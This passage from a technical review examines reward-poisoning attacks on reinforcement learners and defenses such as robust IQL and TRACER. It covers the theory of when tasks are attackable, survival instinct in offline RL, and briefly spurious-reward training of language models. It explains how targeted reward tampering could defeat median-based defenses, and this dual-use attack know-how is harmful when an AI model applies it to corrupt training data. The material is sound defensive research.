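IQL and Decision Transformer did well under both random and reversed rewards. Under random rewards, EDAC and MSG did worse than behaviour cloning, so on balance the rewards harmed them. CQL scored nearly the same as IQL under random rewards. Its low average under reversed rewards comes mostly from HalfCheetah, where it scored −1.7; on the other two tasks it was 6 to 8 points behind IQL. On medium-expert data with random rewards, CQL and IQL both averaged 94.

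Yang, Zhong and colleagues conclude that adversarial corruption is harder to withstand than random corruption. Their results support this on average across all four kinds of data, but the evidence is much weaker for rewards alone. EDAC, MSG and SQL all scored higher with reversed (adversarial) rewards than with random ones, and IQL scored only about one point lower.

This makes sense, because the "adversarial" attack flips the signs of a random 30% of rewards instead of targeting particular ones. The average reward for any action in any state becomes 0.7r − 0.3r = 0.4r, so every policy's return shrinks to 40% of its true value. Random replacement shrinks it only to 70% but adds much more noise. Replacing a true reward of 3 changes it by about 15 on average, while flipping its sign changes it by 6. The best policy remains the best under both attacks, so they mainly test how well the learner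 copes with noise.

For Decision Transformer, much of that noise cancels. After the reversal, a 1,000-step HalfCheetah episode that earned 5 points per step has a recorded return of about 2,000, give or take 145. An episode that earned 4 points per step has one of about 1,600, give or take 116, so the better episode will nearly always still have the higher recorded return.

When the attacker multiplies the chosen rewards by −2 instead of −1, the average reward falls to 0.7r − 0.6r = 0.1r, which leaves much less to learn from. SQL, second only to robust IQL at the smaller scale, fell from 78.1 to −0.3 on Walker2d and from 57.9 to 0.6 on Hopper, the lowest score on each task. IQL dropped to 22.9 on Walker2d and 24.7 on Hopper. Robust IQL still scored 81.1 on Walker2d but only 35.5 on Hopper. The algorithms' ranking therefore depends on how much the attacker changes the rewards, even when the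 transitions are chosen in the same way.

### Why IQL held up, and what robust IQL adds

Yang, Zhong and colleagues attribute IQL's resilience to its policy learning by weighted copying. When they kept IQL's value learning but had the policy maximise Q directly, the score fell to almost zero. It fell less when they kept the weighted copying and simplified the value learning. But they ran this test with states, actions, rewards and next states all corrupted at once. CQL's policy maximises Q, and CQL matched IQL under random rewards, so weighted copying may matter less when only the rewards are corrupted.

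They also prove a bound. Apart from ordinary copying errors, corruption lowers the value of IQL's policy by at most

2R_max/(1 − γ)² · √(Mζ/N)

where R_max is the largest possible reward, N is the number of transitions and M, which is at least 1, measures how well the data cover the policy. If only rewards are false, ζ is twice the sum of the changes. With γ = 0.99, the first factor is 20,000 R_max, while the values of two policies can never differ by more than 200 R_max. The bound therefore says something only if ζ/N is below 0.0001, far less than in these experiments. The proof also takes the optimal values as given, which leaves out the spread of false rewards from state to state. It supports the idea that IQL tolerates very slight corruption, but can't explain the benchmark results.

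A simpler mechanism probably contributes. Shrinking the rewards to 40% also shrinks the advantages to 40%, which has the same effect on the weights as lowering β from 3 to 1.2. IQL then copies good and bad recorded actions more evenly, which brings it closer to behaviour cloning, so its performance drops only modestly when the data are decent.

Robust IQL rescales the states, which helps against all kinds of corruption, and makes two changes to how the learner handles values. The first is the Huber loss. For an error x and a threshold h, it is

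x²/(2h) if |x| ≤ h, and |x| − h/2 otherwise

With h = 1, an error of 33 affects the network's update no more than an error of 1 does, unlike under squared error. Estimates therefore move from the mean of the samples towards their median. If similar transitions have a true reward of r and 30% of their recorded rewards have the wrong sign, the mean is 0.4r but the median is still r.

The other change is to train several Q-networks, usually five, and use a low quantile of their estimates. If the estimates are 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110, the 25% quantile is 95. The estimates tend to vary more for corrupted transitions, so those transitions get lower values and the policy copies them less. With two networks and a quantile of zero, this is the same as taking the minimum, which TD3, SAC and standard IQL already do. In most tests, standard IQL did better than a version with one network, but not when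 the next states were corrupted. When each component was tested separately, the Huber loss helped more against false rewards than the quantile did.

Robust IQL scored about 11 points higher than IQL under random rewards and 7 points higher under reversed ones. The difference was larger in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze and gets a reward only at the goal. With 20% of rewards corrupted at random, IQL averaged 5.6 over four mazes and robust IQL averaged 33. Decision Transformer scored zero, but this may have nothing to do with poisoning, because behaviour cloning, which doesn't use rewards, also scored zero. Part of robust IQL's lead may come from tuning. Yang, Zhong and colleagues chose the number of networks, the quantile and the Huber threshold separately for each task and type of corruption, which an operator can't do without knowing how the data were corrupted.

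### Later methods

*Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces TRACER, which learns a distribution of possible values for each transition. A wide distribution suggests that the transition is corrupted, so TRACER gives it less weight. TRACER also keeps robust IQL's Huber loss, multiple networks and weighted copying.

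TRACER brought no overall gain over robust IQL against the same reward corruption. It averaged 70.4 under random rewards and 65.0 under reversed ones, compared with 70.5 and 65.0 for robust IQL. It did slightly better on Walker2d and slightly worse on HalfCheetah. TRACER does better than robust IQL against other kinds of corruption, especially when several occur at once.

The scores for IQL, CQL and robust IQL in the TRACER paper match the earlier paper's to the decimal, so they are evidently from the same runs. But UWMSG's score on Walker2d with reversed rewards is 52.9 in the earlier paper and 35.1 in the TRACER paper. This 18-point difference for one algorithm under one attack is larger than many of the gaps between algorithms.

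Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, build on Decision Transformer, which did especially well in their tests when only a tenth of the data was available. Their Robust Decision Transformer predicts rewards as well as actions and adds three safeguards. It randomly drops parts of its internal representation of the inputs during training. It weights each prediction target by exp(−β · error²), so with β = 1 an error of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.78 and an error of 3 gives about 0.0001. If a recorded action or reward is an extreme enough outlier, the method permanently replaces it with the model's own prediction and, for a reward, recalculates the returns-to-go. Robust Decision Transformer outperformed Decision Transformer on average over corrupted states, actions and rewards, but that average doesn't show how much the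 safeguards help against false rewards.

Work from 2025 has moved further towards mixed corruption. *ADG* (2025) uses a diffusion model to repair the data before offline training. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) deals with learners that start from a fixed data set and continue online, with corruption in both phases. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, train IQL and robust IQL with an optimiser that favours solutions where small changes to the network's weights hardly affect the loss. Their method targets corrupted observations and mixed corruption, where even robust algorithms still fail.

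### Whether the rankings would survive a stronger attack

The "adversarial" reward attack used to test robust IQL and TRACER is essentially the random reversal that Xu, Gumaste and Singh used as a weak baseline. On Walker2d medium-replay, IQL scored 73.5 under this attack in one paper and 78.7 in the other. The policy contrast attack, with the same limit on the total change to the rewards, reduced IQL's score to 31.9.

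Robust IQL's main protection against false rewards works only if they are scattered. Suppose a data set has 1,000 transitions from similar states, each with a reward of about 3, and the robot took the good action in 100 of them. Reversing 30% of all the rewards at random changes about 30 of those 100, so their median is still 3. An attacker who picks targets can set all 100 to −3. This changes only a third as many rewards, but it makes both the mean and the median for the good action wrong. The Huber loss can't correct them, because the true rewards for that action are no longer in the data.

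The later methods could have the same weakness. TRACER looks for transitions with uncertain values, and Robust Decision Transformer looks for rewards that the model predicts badly. If all the rewards for similar actions are false in the same way, a model can learn to predict them well, so the false rewards may no longer stand out. The few true rewards nearby might look like outliers instead. This is a prediction from how the methods work, and only an experiment could confirm it.

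Weighted copying may still help, as AWAC's result suggests, but it isn't reliable protection. In the tests by Yang, Zhong and colleagues, IQL scored 31.9 on Walker2d medium-replay under the policy contrast attack, still about twice behaviour cloning's 16.0. On HalfCheetah medium-replay, however, IQL scored 1.7 under the "random policy promote" attack, while behaviour cloning scored 35.8. Testing whether robust IQL should rank first would require training it and the competing algorithms on the same data after an attack that selects its targets. The closest existing test compared four algorithms on Hopper medium-expert under a single attack, but it didn't include robust IQL.

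## The view that the task decides

Most of the arguments so far depend on an attacker being able to make a bad policy look best with little tampering. This is impossible for some combinations of task and target policy. A task is attackable with respect to a target policy if an attacker can install that policy with a total amount of reward tampering that grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so that the average per episode falls towards zero. Otherwise the task is intrinsically robust to that policy.

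### Actions that share features

The idea comes from linear bandits. In a linear bandit, each action has a list of known numbers, called its features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them. The learner doesn't know the weights, but they are the same for all actions, so a reward for one action also changes the learner's estimates for the others. If each action is recommending a film and the features describe the film's genre, a viewer's rating of one comedy changes the prediction for every other comedy.

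*When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) gives an example with three actions and true weights (1, 1). The last column adds a set of false weights.

| Action | Features | True reward | Reward with weights (−1, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Second | (1, 2) | 3 | −1 |
| Third | (−1, 2) | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the attacker wants the learner to settle on the first action. To keep the total tampering low, the attacker has to leave that action's reward at 1, as in the earlier attacks, which fixes the second weight at 1. With weights (a, 1), the other two actions have rewards of 2 + a and 2 − a. These always add up to 4, so at least one is 2 or more, and the first action can't look best. Without the third action the attack would be easy, since weights of (−2, 1) lower the second action's reward to 0.

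In an ordinary bandit, where actions share no features, the attacker can lower each rival's reward separately. Wang and colleagues conclude that such tasks are always attackable, which explains why earlier work on bandits found no robust tasks. (Their proof lowers the rivals' rewards as far as necessary, so a limit on the size of rewards could still get in the way.)

But the three-action task resists only that one target. The false weights in the last column leave the third action's reward at 1 and make it appear the best, so an attacker can install the third action with little poisoning. Its true reward is the same as the first action's, and the learner loses 2 points per round compared with the truly best action.

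### Rewards that can't fall below zero

Tasks with states can resist poisoning for a different reason. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker whose poisoned rewards must stay between 0 and 1, like the true ones. Its example has two states, two steps per episode and two actions, "stay" and "switch". Staying gives a reward of 0.25 in the first state and 0.6 in the second, and switching gives 1 in either state. The attacker wants the agent always to stay.

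An agent that starts in the first state and always stays gets 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If it switches first and then stays, the attacker can cut the reward for switching to no lower than 0. The agent still gets 0.6 for staying in the second state, because staying is the target action there and the attacker cannot change its reward. Switching first therefore always earns at least 0.1 more than following the target policy.

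If the attacker could report a reward of −0.2 for switching, the departure would give only 0.4 and the attack would work. Rangi and colleagues prove that without limits on the poisoned rewards, an attacker can install any target policy in a finite task, against any learner whose regret grows no faster than √T. The total change to the rewards grows roughly as √T. The attacker starts without knowing the task and estimates only its rewards, never its transitions. It then penalises each non-target action so heavily that even the best continuation wouldn't make up for the penalty.

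They also show that an attacker who can replace the agent's actions as well as its rewards succeeds even when rewards must stay between 0 and 1. Whenever the learner departs from the target policy, the attacker executes the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. In the two-state task, the attacker needs to do both. Changing rewards alone fails, and replacing actions alone can at best make departing from the target policy worth exactly as much as following it.

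Even against an attacker who can change only rewards and must keep them between 0 and 1, robustness depends only on how the total change to rewards grows with the number of episodes. Suppose the attacker sets the reward for switching to 0 and raises the reward for staying in the first state from 0.25 to just over 0.3. The target policy then gives a return of just over 0.6 and becomes the best. The attacker has to add just over 0.1 to the rewards in every episode that starts in the first state, so the total change grows in proportion to the number of episodes, and the task counts as robust. But 0.1 is only 5% of the highest possible return of 2. Over 10,000 episodes, the attacker would change rewards by about 1,000 points in total, plus any changes made while the learner still tries switching.

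### A test for tasks with states and shared features

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues combine the two settings. They study linear Markov decision processes, or linear MDPs, in which both rewards and transitions depend linearly on features. Each pair of state s and action a has a list φ(s, a) of d features, with a length of at most 1. At each step h of an episode:

r_h(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ_h

P_h(next state | s, a) = φ₁(s, a) P_h⁽¹⁾(next state) + … + φ_d(s, a) P_h⁽ᵈ⁾(next state)

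The first equation gives the reward as a weighted sum of the features, with weights θ_h. The second gives the distribution over next states as a weighted sum of fixed distributions, one for each feature, with the feature values as weights. Together they make the Q-function linear in the features too. The features can be complicated, such as the output of a neural network. A finite task is the special case in which every state–action pair has its own feature.

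The attacker looks for false weights θ†_h that make the target policy π† look best. To find out whether any exist, the attacker solves an optimisation problem:

maximise ε over ε and θ†₁, …, θ†_H, subject to

1. Q†_h(s, π†(s)) ≥ ε + Q†_h(s, a) for every action a other than π†(s)
2. φ(s, π†(s)) · θ†_h = φ(s, π†(s)) · θ_h
3. ‖θ†_h‖ ≤ √d

Conditions 1 and 2 apply at every step h, in every state s that the target policy can reach at that step. Q† is the value of an action under the false rewards if the agent follows the target policy afterwards.

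Condition 1 makes the target action better than every alternative by at least ε. Condition 2 keeps the rewards for target actions true, so the attacker changes no rewards while the learner follows the target policy. Condition 3 holds the false weights to the same size limit that the definition of a linear MDP sets for the true ones. The problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one, and standard software can solve it efficiently for finite tasks.

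Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that the task is attackable with respect to π† if and only if ε*, the largest possible ε, is positive. When each episode has a single step, this reduces to the condition that Wang and colleagues found for linear bandits. If a cap on the change to each reward replaces condition 3, the theorem also covers the finite tasks for which Zhang and colleagues derived thresholds.

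The same task with the same target policy can be robust or attackable, depending on what range of rewards the learner would accept. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues treat the two-state example as a special case with ε* = 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, but that value requires false rewards between 0 and 1. The example has four state–action pairs, so d = 4, and condition 3 by itself allows weights with a length of up to 2. That permits a reward of −0.2 for switching, which makes ε* positive.

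### A one-step example

In an example task with one step, two features and true weights (1, 0), the target action has features (0.5, 0) and a reward of 0.5. Condition 2 fixes the first false weight at 1, because any other value would change the target's reward. Condition 3 requires the squares of the two weights to add up to at most 2, so the second weight can be anything from −1 to 1. The table shows how far the attacker can lower the reward of a single rival action, depending on the rival's features.

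| Rival's features | True reward | Lowest false reward | ε* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| (0.9, 0.3) | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

In the first row, the rival's reward depends only on the first weight, so the attacker can't lower it without also lowering the target's reward. In the third row, weights of (1, −1) lower the rival's reward to 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, well below the target's 0.5. In the second row, the attacker can lower the rival's reward, but not by enough, because that would take a second weight below about −1.33, which condition 3 rules out.

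The attacker has to change the rewards far more in the first row than in the third. In the third row, the attacker changes the reward by 0.6 each time the learner takes the rival action. A learner with a regret of √T, or 1,000 after a million episodes, would take that action at most 1,000/0.3 ≈ 3,300 times, so the changes would total about 2,000. In the first row, a learner that fits linear weights always estimates the rival's reward at twice the target's. The target can look better only if both estimates are negative, so the attacker has to subtract more than 0.5 from the target's reward in nearly every episode, for a total of about 500,000 over a million episodes.

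### Why the sign of ε* matters

If ε* is positive, the attacker reports the reward φ(s, a) · θ†_h whenever the learner deviates from the target policy. When the learner follows the policy, the true reward already has that value. The learner therefore faces a single consistent task in which each target action is better than any other action by at least ε*. The earlier bound on the total cost, B · R(T)/g, applies with the gap g = ε*, so the cost grows more slowly than T.

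This half of the proof seems to need one more condition. Q† assumes the agent returns to the target policy after a single departure. If the departure leads to a state the target policy never reaches, conditions 1 and 2 don't apply there. The learner might find a better action in that state than the target policy's, and the departure could then give a higher return than following the target policy, even though ε* is positive.

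If ε* is negative, it's enough to find one no-regret learner that no cheap attack can mislead. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use LSVI-UCB, which estimates Q-values by linear regression and adds a bonus to actions whose values are still uncertain. Their proof supposes that a cheap attack does work on this learner and derives a contradiction:

1. The learner follows the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes. The total tampering is small compared with the number of true rewards it sees for target actions, so it learns the true values of those actions.
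2. It rarely tries other actions, so they keep larger bonuses if their features contain something that the target actions' features don't. Since the learner still chooses the target actions, the other actions' estimated values can't be higher.
3. The learner's estimates therefore correspond to false weights that meet all three conditions with an ε of at least 0, which is impossible if ε* is negative.

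A separate argument covers the case where ε* is exactly 0. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues describe the learner as standard LSVI-UCB, but their proof uses a different setting for regularisation, which pulls the estimated weights towards zero. Its strength is normally fixed, but they let it grow with the square root of the number of episodes, which keeps the estimates small enough to satisfy condition 3. They show that this version is still a no-regret learner, but their bound on its regret grows as T^(3/4) instead of √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two bounds after a million episodes are about 32,000 and 1,000.

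### Robustness still depends on the learner

Under this definition, a task is attackable if the attacker can succeed against every no-regret learner, and robust if at least one no-regret learner resists. Other learners may still be easy to poison on a robust task.

In the first row of the one-step example, suppose the learner ignores the features and keeps a separate average for each action, with enough exploration to be a no-regret learner. The attacker reports a reward of 0.2 for the rival and leaves the target's 0.5 alone. Separate averages can fit both rewards, so the learner settles on the target action, and the attacker has to change the rewards only a little in total. A linear learner resists because it fits a single weight to both actions' rewards, and its many true rewards for the target action outweigh a few false ones for the rival.

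The protection therefore comes from an assumption that is true of the task and built into the learner. That assumption also limits the linear learner, which couldn't represent a real task in which the target gave 0.5 and the rival 0.2. A deep network flexible enough to learn that task could also learn those values from poisoned rewards when they are false.

Even in attackable tasks, the learner affects how much an attacker has to change the rewards. Wang and colleagues designed an attack for linear bandits that starts without knowing the weights. The total change it makes to the rewards over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4) against LinUCB, a standard learner, and roughly as T^(4/5) against Robust Phase Elimination, which was designed to tolerate some corrupted rewards. For a million rounds, that is about 32,000 compared with 63,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms. In simulations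 with 30 actions and 10,000 rounds, the attack also changed the rewards more against Robust Phase Elimination, which took the target action less often than LinUCB did, though both learners ended up taking it most of the time.

### Tests on HalfCheetah and three other tasks

Robot control and other realistic tasks don't come with features that make them linear. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues therefore used CTRL, a method built on SAC that trains neural networks to produce features in which the rewards and transitions are approximately linear. Each training run gives somewhat different features. They stopped runs early, solved the optimisation problem for each set of features, and repeated this until they had 100 attackable and 100 robust instances of each task.

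The tasks were HalfCheetah, MountainCar, Pendulum and FrozenLake, a small grid world where the agent must cross ice to reach a gift. The learners were LSVI-UCB and CTRL-UCB, which learns its features with CTRL. To get a target policy, the researchers trained an agent on a modified reward, for example one that makes the cheetah run backwards. They then attacked each learner for up to 20,000 episodes, with full knowledge of the features and weights. They also ran Xu and Singh's targeted attack as a baseline.

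The table shows how often the learned behaviour matched the prediction. A match means that the learner showed the target behaviour on an attackable instance, or didn't show it on a robust one.

| Task | Target behaviour | Attackable instances | Robust instances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | Runs backwards on average | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | Is on the side of the wrong hill on average | 98% | 88% |
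| Pendulum | Holds an angle within 5° of 90° | 97% | 93% |
| FrozenLake | Doesn't reach the gift | 98% | 93% |

The target behaviour appeared in 393 of the 400 attackable instances and in 35 of the 400 robust ones. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the attacker's total cost early in training. Later costs stayed below that line in every attackable instance, but did not stay below it in 92% to 100% of robust instances.

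The sign of ε* clearly separated the two groups, but some of the behaviour measures are crude. A FrozenLake agent that wanders because it has learned nothing counts as a successful attack, and a HalfCheetah robot that barely moves forwards counts as having resisted one. The researchers didn't compare the learners' true returns with their clean returns, so the results don't show how much performance the robust instances preserved.

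They also checked how sensitive the predictions are to errors, using artificial linear tasks with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 features. They added random noise to the reward weights and counted how often the prediction stayed the same.

| Standard deviation of the noise | ε* above 0.1 | ε* between −0.1 and 0.1 | ε* below −0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 100% | 94% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 73% | 99% |
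| 0.2 | 98% | 60% | 100% |

Clear verdicts hardly changed, but near the boundary agreement fell to 60%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Noise in the transitions never changed the verdict, but noise in the features often did, even at low levels, because the features enter the conditions directly. This is a problem for practical use, since on a real task a neural network has to estimate the features.

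### What the verdict applies to

All 200 HalfCheetah instances have the same simulated robot, physics and true reward function. They differ only in the features that CTRL learned. The experiment can therefore show only whether HalfCheetah is robust or attackable for a learner with particular features, not whether the task itself is. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction for a learned representation may not hold for the original environment.

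Stopping training early may also have influenced the results. CTRL's representations become more similar as training converges, so some of the difference between the two groups could come from how well trained the features were. With crude features, a learner might fail to learn to run backwards even if the true reward were for doing so. Training each robust instance directly on the target behaviour, without an attacker, would show whether this happened.

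The experiments also leave out the algorithms in the earlier comparisons. PPO, TD3 and SAC adjust their internal features as they learn, and none of them has a no-regret guarantee, so the theorem doesn't predict how they would respond. The task also can't explain why SAC did better than TD3 on Hopper, since both faced the same robot, attack and budget. The two findings are compatible, because the theorem describes how the attacker's cost grows as training continues indefinitely, while the Hopper experiment measured the damage from a fixed budget in 600,000 steps.

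An untargeted attacker also has far more options than the theorem covers. A cheetah that can't be taught to run backwards with little poisoning might still learn to stand still or fall on its back. Showing that a task protects performance in general would require checking that no bad policy is attackable. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend their test to attackers who accept any of several actions in each state, but only for policies that visit the same states. Policies that visit different states need separate checks, and a robot with continuous actions has infinitely many such policies.

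## How the design of a benchmark can look like robustness

A learner can end up with a good policy even when the false rewards favour a bad one. Sometimes this is because the algorithm is robust, but the task may also penalise bad behaviour by ending the episode early, or the data may contain little bad behaviour to learn from. An experimenter who compares only the returns with and without the attack can't tell which explanation is right.

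### Constant changes and episode length

The uniform random attack shifts every reward by the same amount on average. If that amount is c, a policy π with a true return of V(π) and episodes of L(π) steps appears to earn V(π) + c · L(π), and the lead of one policy over another becomes

[V(π₁) − V(π₂)] + c · [L(π₁) − L(π₂)]

In Lemma 5.2, Xu and colleagues use this to identify the cases, described earlier, where the attack can't favour a worse policy. The second term is zero if all episodes are equally long, and a bonus (positive c) widens the lead of better policies if they last longer. (Xu and colleagues define the attack as adding Δ but subtract Δ in their theorem. The lemma holds only with the theorem's sign, so its "negative Δ" means a bonus.)

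The table applies this to HalfCheetah and Hopper. The returns are round figures, and the hopper that falls does so at step 20.

| Policy | Steps | True return | +2 per step | −2 per step | −4 per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheetah runs | 1,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Cheetah stands still | 1,000 | 0 | 2,000 | −2,000 | −4,000 |
| Hopper hops | 1,000 | 3,500 | 5,500 | 1,500 | −500 |
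| Hopper stands still | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | −1,000 | −3,000 |
| Hopper falls | 20 | 30 | 70 | −10 | −50 |

The running cheetah stays 10,000 points ahead whatever the attacker adds or subtracts. On Hopper, the bonus increases hopping's lead over falling from 3,470 to 5,430 points, which gives the learner an extra reason to stay upright. A penalty above about 1 point per step makes falling look better than standing still, and one above about 3.5 makes it look better than hopping too. Between those two values, hopping is still the best policy, but a learner that has to master standing first might never learn to hop.

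Xu and colleagues' budgets kept the random attack well below these levels. With penalties of 25 points, the attack would have to change the reward on about 14% of steps to take away an average of 3.5 points per step. Their limit of 2,500 points per episode would prevent this anyway, since a good hopper would still have 1,000 points left.

The lemma doesn't guarantee that a bonus is harmless on Hopper, because longer episodes don't always score higher there. A robot that earns 3.5 points per step and falls at step 800 gets 2,800, while one that stands still for 1,000 steps gets 1,000. A bonus of more than 9 points per step would put the standing robot ahead, although hopping for the whole episode would still score highest.

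Two of the simpler tasks show how much the sign of the reward matters. Subtracting 1.1 from every CartPole reward, as in Zhang and colleagues' baseline attack, makes dropping the pole the best policy. MountainCar already subtracts 1 point per step until the car reaches the goal, so the same change raises the penalty to 2.1 points per step and strengthens the incentive to get there quickly. The same learner could therefore look fragile on CartPole and robust on MountainCar.

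### Good policies from useless rewards

Offline data can hide the effect of false rewards even when the attacker replaces all of them. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained learners on standard data sets after setting every reward to zero, drawing each one at random between 0 and 1, or reversing the sign of the true reward. They credit Shin, Dragan and Brown with observing earlier that offline learners can do well with zero or random rewards.

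Li and colleagues tested IQL, CQL, Decision Transformer and two provably pessimistic algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, which judge a policy by a deliberately low estimate of its value. They used 15 D4RL data sets for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, plus 15 robot-arm tasks, and trained about 16,000 agents. The table gives some of ATAC's normalised scores, averaged over 10 runs. "Random" data come from a policy that acts at random, and the second column gives the average score of the recorded episodes.

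| Data set | Recorded episodes | Behaviour cloning | True rewards | Zero | Random | Reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
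| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On Hopper medium, ATAC did better with any of the wrong rewards than with the true ones. It also far outscored behaviour cloning, so it wasn't just copying the data. With wrong rewards, its robot stayed up for nearly all of the 1,000 steps, while the recorded episodes lasted 457 steps on average.

Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with the coverage of the data. Pessimism penalizes even actions that lead out of the data only many steps later, so the learner tends to learn behaviour that it can continue indefinitely without leaving the data. They call this a survival instinct. In Hopper medium, the longest episodes are also the best, so a policy that survives is usually a good one.

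This can work even when every step appears to have a negative reward. Li and colleagues let ATAC's value estimates fall to twice the worst possible discounted return. If the worst reversed reward is −6 and γ = 0.99, the lower limit is −1,200. Hopping forever at −3.5 per step has a value of −350, so its estimated value can still be much higher than that of leaving the data.

Formally, the learner approximately solves the problem of maximising the false return while never leaving the data. Li and colleagues call a data set positively biased if every near-optimal solution to this problem also has a high true return. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner does well on such data, and they describe offline learning as doubly robust because it can succeed with either correct rewards or favourable data. The proof does not account for the difficulty of finding a policy that survives.

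Expert data are the extreme case, because a policy can stay within them only by following the expert. On the HalfCheetah expert data, ATAC scored 94.0 with true rewards and 93.1 with reversed ones. A poisoning experiment on these data would find almost no damage, even if the attacker reversed every reward.

### Where the effect fades

All HalfCheetah episodes last 1,000 steps, so survival time doesn't distinguish good running from bad. On the medium data, ATAC's scores with wrong rewards were close to behaviour cloning's. On the medium-expert data, which contain both mediocre and excellent running, ATAC's scores with wrong rewards were more than 20 points below behaviour cloning's and about half its scores with true rewards.

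Medium-replay data also weaken the effect, because they come from many policies and offer more ways to survive. With these data, ATAC lost between 24 and 53 points on Hopper, though it still beat behaviour cloning. IQL fell from 61.0 to between 1.5 and 16.5, and CQL from 79.7 to between 1.9 and 7.6. So more varied data can make a learner depend more on correct rewards, even though they allow better policies when the rewards are correct.

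The scores for IQL and CQL on Hopper and Walker2d depend on how the data were edited as well as on the algorithms' sensitivity to rewards. Before training with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the transitions in which the robot falls. If a recorded fall ends the episode, the learner can treat falling as a way to stay within the data forever. They also trained every learner except Decision Transformer with true rewards and the falls deleted.

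| Data set and learner | True rewards | True rewards, falls deleted | Zero, falls deleted | Random, falls deleted | Reversed, falls deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker2d medium, ATAC | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d medium, IQL | 78.4 | 39.3 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 53.3 |
| Walker2d medium, CQL | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| Hopper random, ATAC | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |

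After the falls were deleted, CQL failed on Walker2d even with the true rewards, so its low scores with wrong rewards are not evidence that it is fragile. Li and colleagues suggest that its value estimates may have become unstable. In the last row, much of ATAC's apparent gain from wrong rewards comes from deleting the falls.

This matters for reward poisoning because an attacker who can change only rewards can't delete the falls. With reversed rewards and the falls left in, a hopper that keeps going has a value of about −350, while one that falls stops losing points. Later tests by Xu, Gumaste and Singh included fully reversed rewards, presumably with the falls still in the data. TD3+BC dropped from 105.9 to 16.9 on Hopper medium-expert, where ATAC had scored 90.4 without the falls. But CQL still scored 67.7 on Walker2d medium, compared with 14.5 in Li and colleagues' experiment. Although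 the first comparison is between different algorithms, the two together suggest that how falls are handled can change the result in either direction.

Tuning probably also made the learners look better than they are. For each data set and each type of reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings of most learners and kept the one with the best true return. Someone with only the false rewards couldn't make that choice. They also ran each setting only twice during tuning. PSPI averaged 101.1 in the tuning runs for Hopper medium-expert with random rewards, but 58.8 over ten new runs.

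### The robot-arm tasks

The robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door or pushing an object, come from the Meta-World benchmark. For each task, Li and colleagues recorded 10 attempts by a scripted policy and 100 by a noisy version of it. In the task of inserting a peg into a hole, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with true rewards and 83% to 92% with wrong ones, while behaviour cloning succeeded 58% of the time. The random and reversed rewards were never negative, so long failed attempts usually collected more reward than short successful ones, but ATAC still learned to succeed.

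Here the experimenters had created the favourable bias themselves. They ended each successful attempt with a marker that the task was over, while failed attempts ran out of time after 500 steps. A pessimistic learner can treat the marked goal as a place where it is safe forever. In the original benchmark, every attempt lasts 500 steps and has no such marker. Li and colleagues say that such data generally lack the bias.

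### The same problem in language models

A similar dispute concerns language models that learn mathematics by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse.

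Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had seen the test problems in training. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, neither model did this for any problem. When they trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that training with spurious rewards makes the model retrieve memorized answers.

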